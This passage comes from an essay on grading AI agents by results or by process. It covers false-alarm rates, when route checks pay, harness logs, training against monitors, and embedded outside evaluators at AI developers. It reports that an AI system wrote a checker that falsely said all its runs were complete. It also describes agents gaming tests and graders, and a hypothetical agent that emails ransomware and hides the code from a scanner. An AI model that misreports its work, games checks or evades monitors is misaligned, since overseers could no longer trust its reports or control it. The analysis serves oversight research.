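Other evidence favours judging by outcomes. In 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that in a months-long forecasting tournament they ran, people held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people held accountable for following good methods. That is plausible for forecasting, where the questions keep changing, feedback arrives regularly, and the official method may not be the best one. In research, an agent that tunes a program gets an accurate score every few minutes and may do best if left to find its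 own method, but an agent that has spent two days on a bad idea is more like the investor.

People in these studies cared about looking competent, but an AI system's training may give it quite different motives, so the findings probably apply better to the human graders than to the systems they grade.

### Valid routes that look wrong

Even an honest grader may mark down good work because it is unfamiliar, as some AI judges of proofs have done. The average error rate can hide this. In the worked example, the route check wrongly flagged 45 of 900 valid results. Suppose 50 of the 900 used an unusual method, and the check flagged 30 of those and only 15 of the other 850. Its false alarm rate is still 5%, but the evaluator loses 60% of the unusual results and under 2% of the ordinary ones. If discoveries come mainly from unusual methods, the check does far more harm than the 5% rate suggests.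 And if the system trains on these grades, it will stop using unusual methods, so those false alarms will disappear and the check will seem to have improved.

Graders can reduce the harm to valid but unusual work by asking narrower questions, such as whether the agent ran the experiments it reports. The answer doesn't depend on how strange the method is, whereas asking whether an expert would do it this way penalises anything new. For proofs, an evaluator can require graders to identify a false step before rejecting one. If there is enough valid work that used unusual methods, the evaluator can also measure false alarms on it separately.

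Some demands for a familiar route are reasonable. A hospital might insist on a method its staff can check, even if the results are slightly worse. Familiarity is then one of the hospital's requirements, and the hospital should state it in advance.

### When a route check pays

A route check is most useful when the result check is weak. If a proof checker has confirmed all 1,000 results and someone has confirmed that the formal statements match the intended claims, none of the results are invalid, and a route check that rejects 5% of them discards 50 good theorems. If the result check is a set of visible tests that an agent can special-case, many of the passing results may be invalid, and even a mediocre route check could help.

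How weak the result check has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *q* be the share of passing results that are invalid, and suppose accepting an invalid result does *L* times as much harm as rejecting a valid one. The route check in the worked example does more good than harm if

0.8 · *q* · *L* > 0.05 · (1 − *q*)

Training against the check replaces 0.8 with 0.2. The table shows how common invalid results must be before the check is worth using, ignoring the cost of running it.

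| Harm from accepting an invalid result, compared with rejecting a valid one | Check catches 80% | Check catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.9% | 20% |
| 10 times as great | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 100 times as great | 0.06% | 0.25% |

For a list of conjectures for mathematicians to explore, rejecting a good one may be about as bad as accepting a bad one, so the route check makes sense only if many are bad. For code that controls a power station, even the weakened check is probably worth running, but it would be a mistake to rely on it because it misses four out of five invalid results.

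Checking the route also costs money. If reading a record costs $20, checking all 1,000 results costs $20,000, or $250 for each of the 80 invalid results caught. If only ten of the 1,000 were invalid and the check caught eight, each catch would cost $2,500. Reading a random tenth of the records would reduce the total to $2,000. That may be enough to estimate how often a system cheats, but it is little help to someone about to use one of the 900 unchecked results.

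It also matters who writes the record. The system being graded writes both the trace and the summary, so a system that learns to mislead can do so in either. The harness, the software that passes an agent's commands to a computer and returns the output, can keep its own record. Claude Fable 5 wrote the checker that wrongly reported all its runs complete, but a harness log would have shown which experiments had run.

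A harness log is better evidence only while the agent can't alter it or get around it. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Even a secure log records only what the agent did, so evaluators who care about its intentions still need the reasoning trace, which may not reflect the agent's actual reasoning.

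The last condition is whether the grade affects training. The obvious way is to use it as a reward, but there are others. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best route score is also selecting for whatever scores well on the check, although the pressure is weaker. A developer who rewrites the training data each time the check finds a problem, then uses the same check to confirm the repair, is also selecting for this.

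Developers can still train on the route in some cases, since the usual reason for finding a problem is to fix it. A sensible compromise is to train on one measure and keep a different one for evaluation. Agrawal and colleagues did something similar when they used a second grader, kept out of training, to show that their step grader had been gamed. Farquhar and colleagues describe how relying on a single measure could go wrong. An agent told to make money discovers that it can email ransomware, and a scanner catches it. If the developer trains the agent against the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. An independent record of the money coming in could still expose the scheme.

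### Who may see the records

Developers hold nearly all the records that matter for judging their most advanced systems, so outsiders can grade the route only if the developer gives them access.

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before its release, which is a kind of result-only grading applied to a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this comes too late. Testing the final version could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company long before its release, and the danger may depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model.

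METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a month in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It explained that it couldn't simply publish its evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with much the same tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove material in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those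 categories.

Access of this kind can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of that report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less basis for raising that possibility.

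The limits showed up in the larger study METR published the same day, November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the predefined categories. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this removal, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

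Readers of that study therefore have METR's conclusions without much of the route to them, which puts them in the position of someone grading by results alone. This matters because, by METR's account, much of the missing evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they don't meet that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors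 can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The agreements do give access to some of the most useful records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people, who will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control and whether anyone would notice such plans in the models' reasoning. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can test versions of the model saved during training, read the logs of the model's attempts, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged.

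Publishing the findings will be harder, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with access to raw reasoning from a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public will learn least about the models that nobody outside can test. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version.

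The terms are less specific about what the companies will do with the findings. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers so they can make improvements. That is a good use of the work. But if OpenAI trains its models until Goodfire's measurements look right, those measurements will become weaker evidence about the next model, and the assessors will need others that OpenAI hasn't trained against.

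Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's business committee, has also asked Anthropic for the missing evidence, in the form of the full version of METR's study of the company's research. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White said the redacted material could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter of the same title (2026), sent that day, Byrne argued that a reason not to publish the evidence is no reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.
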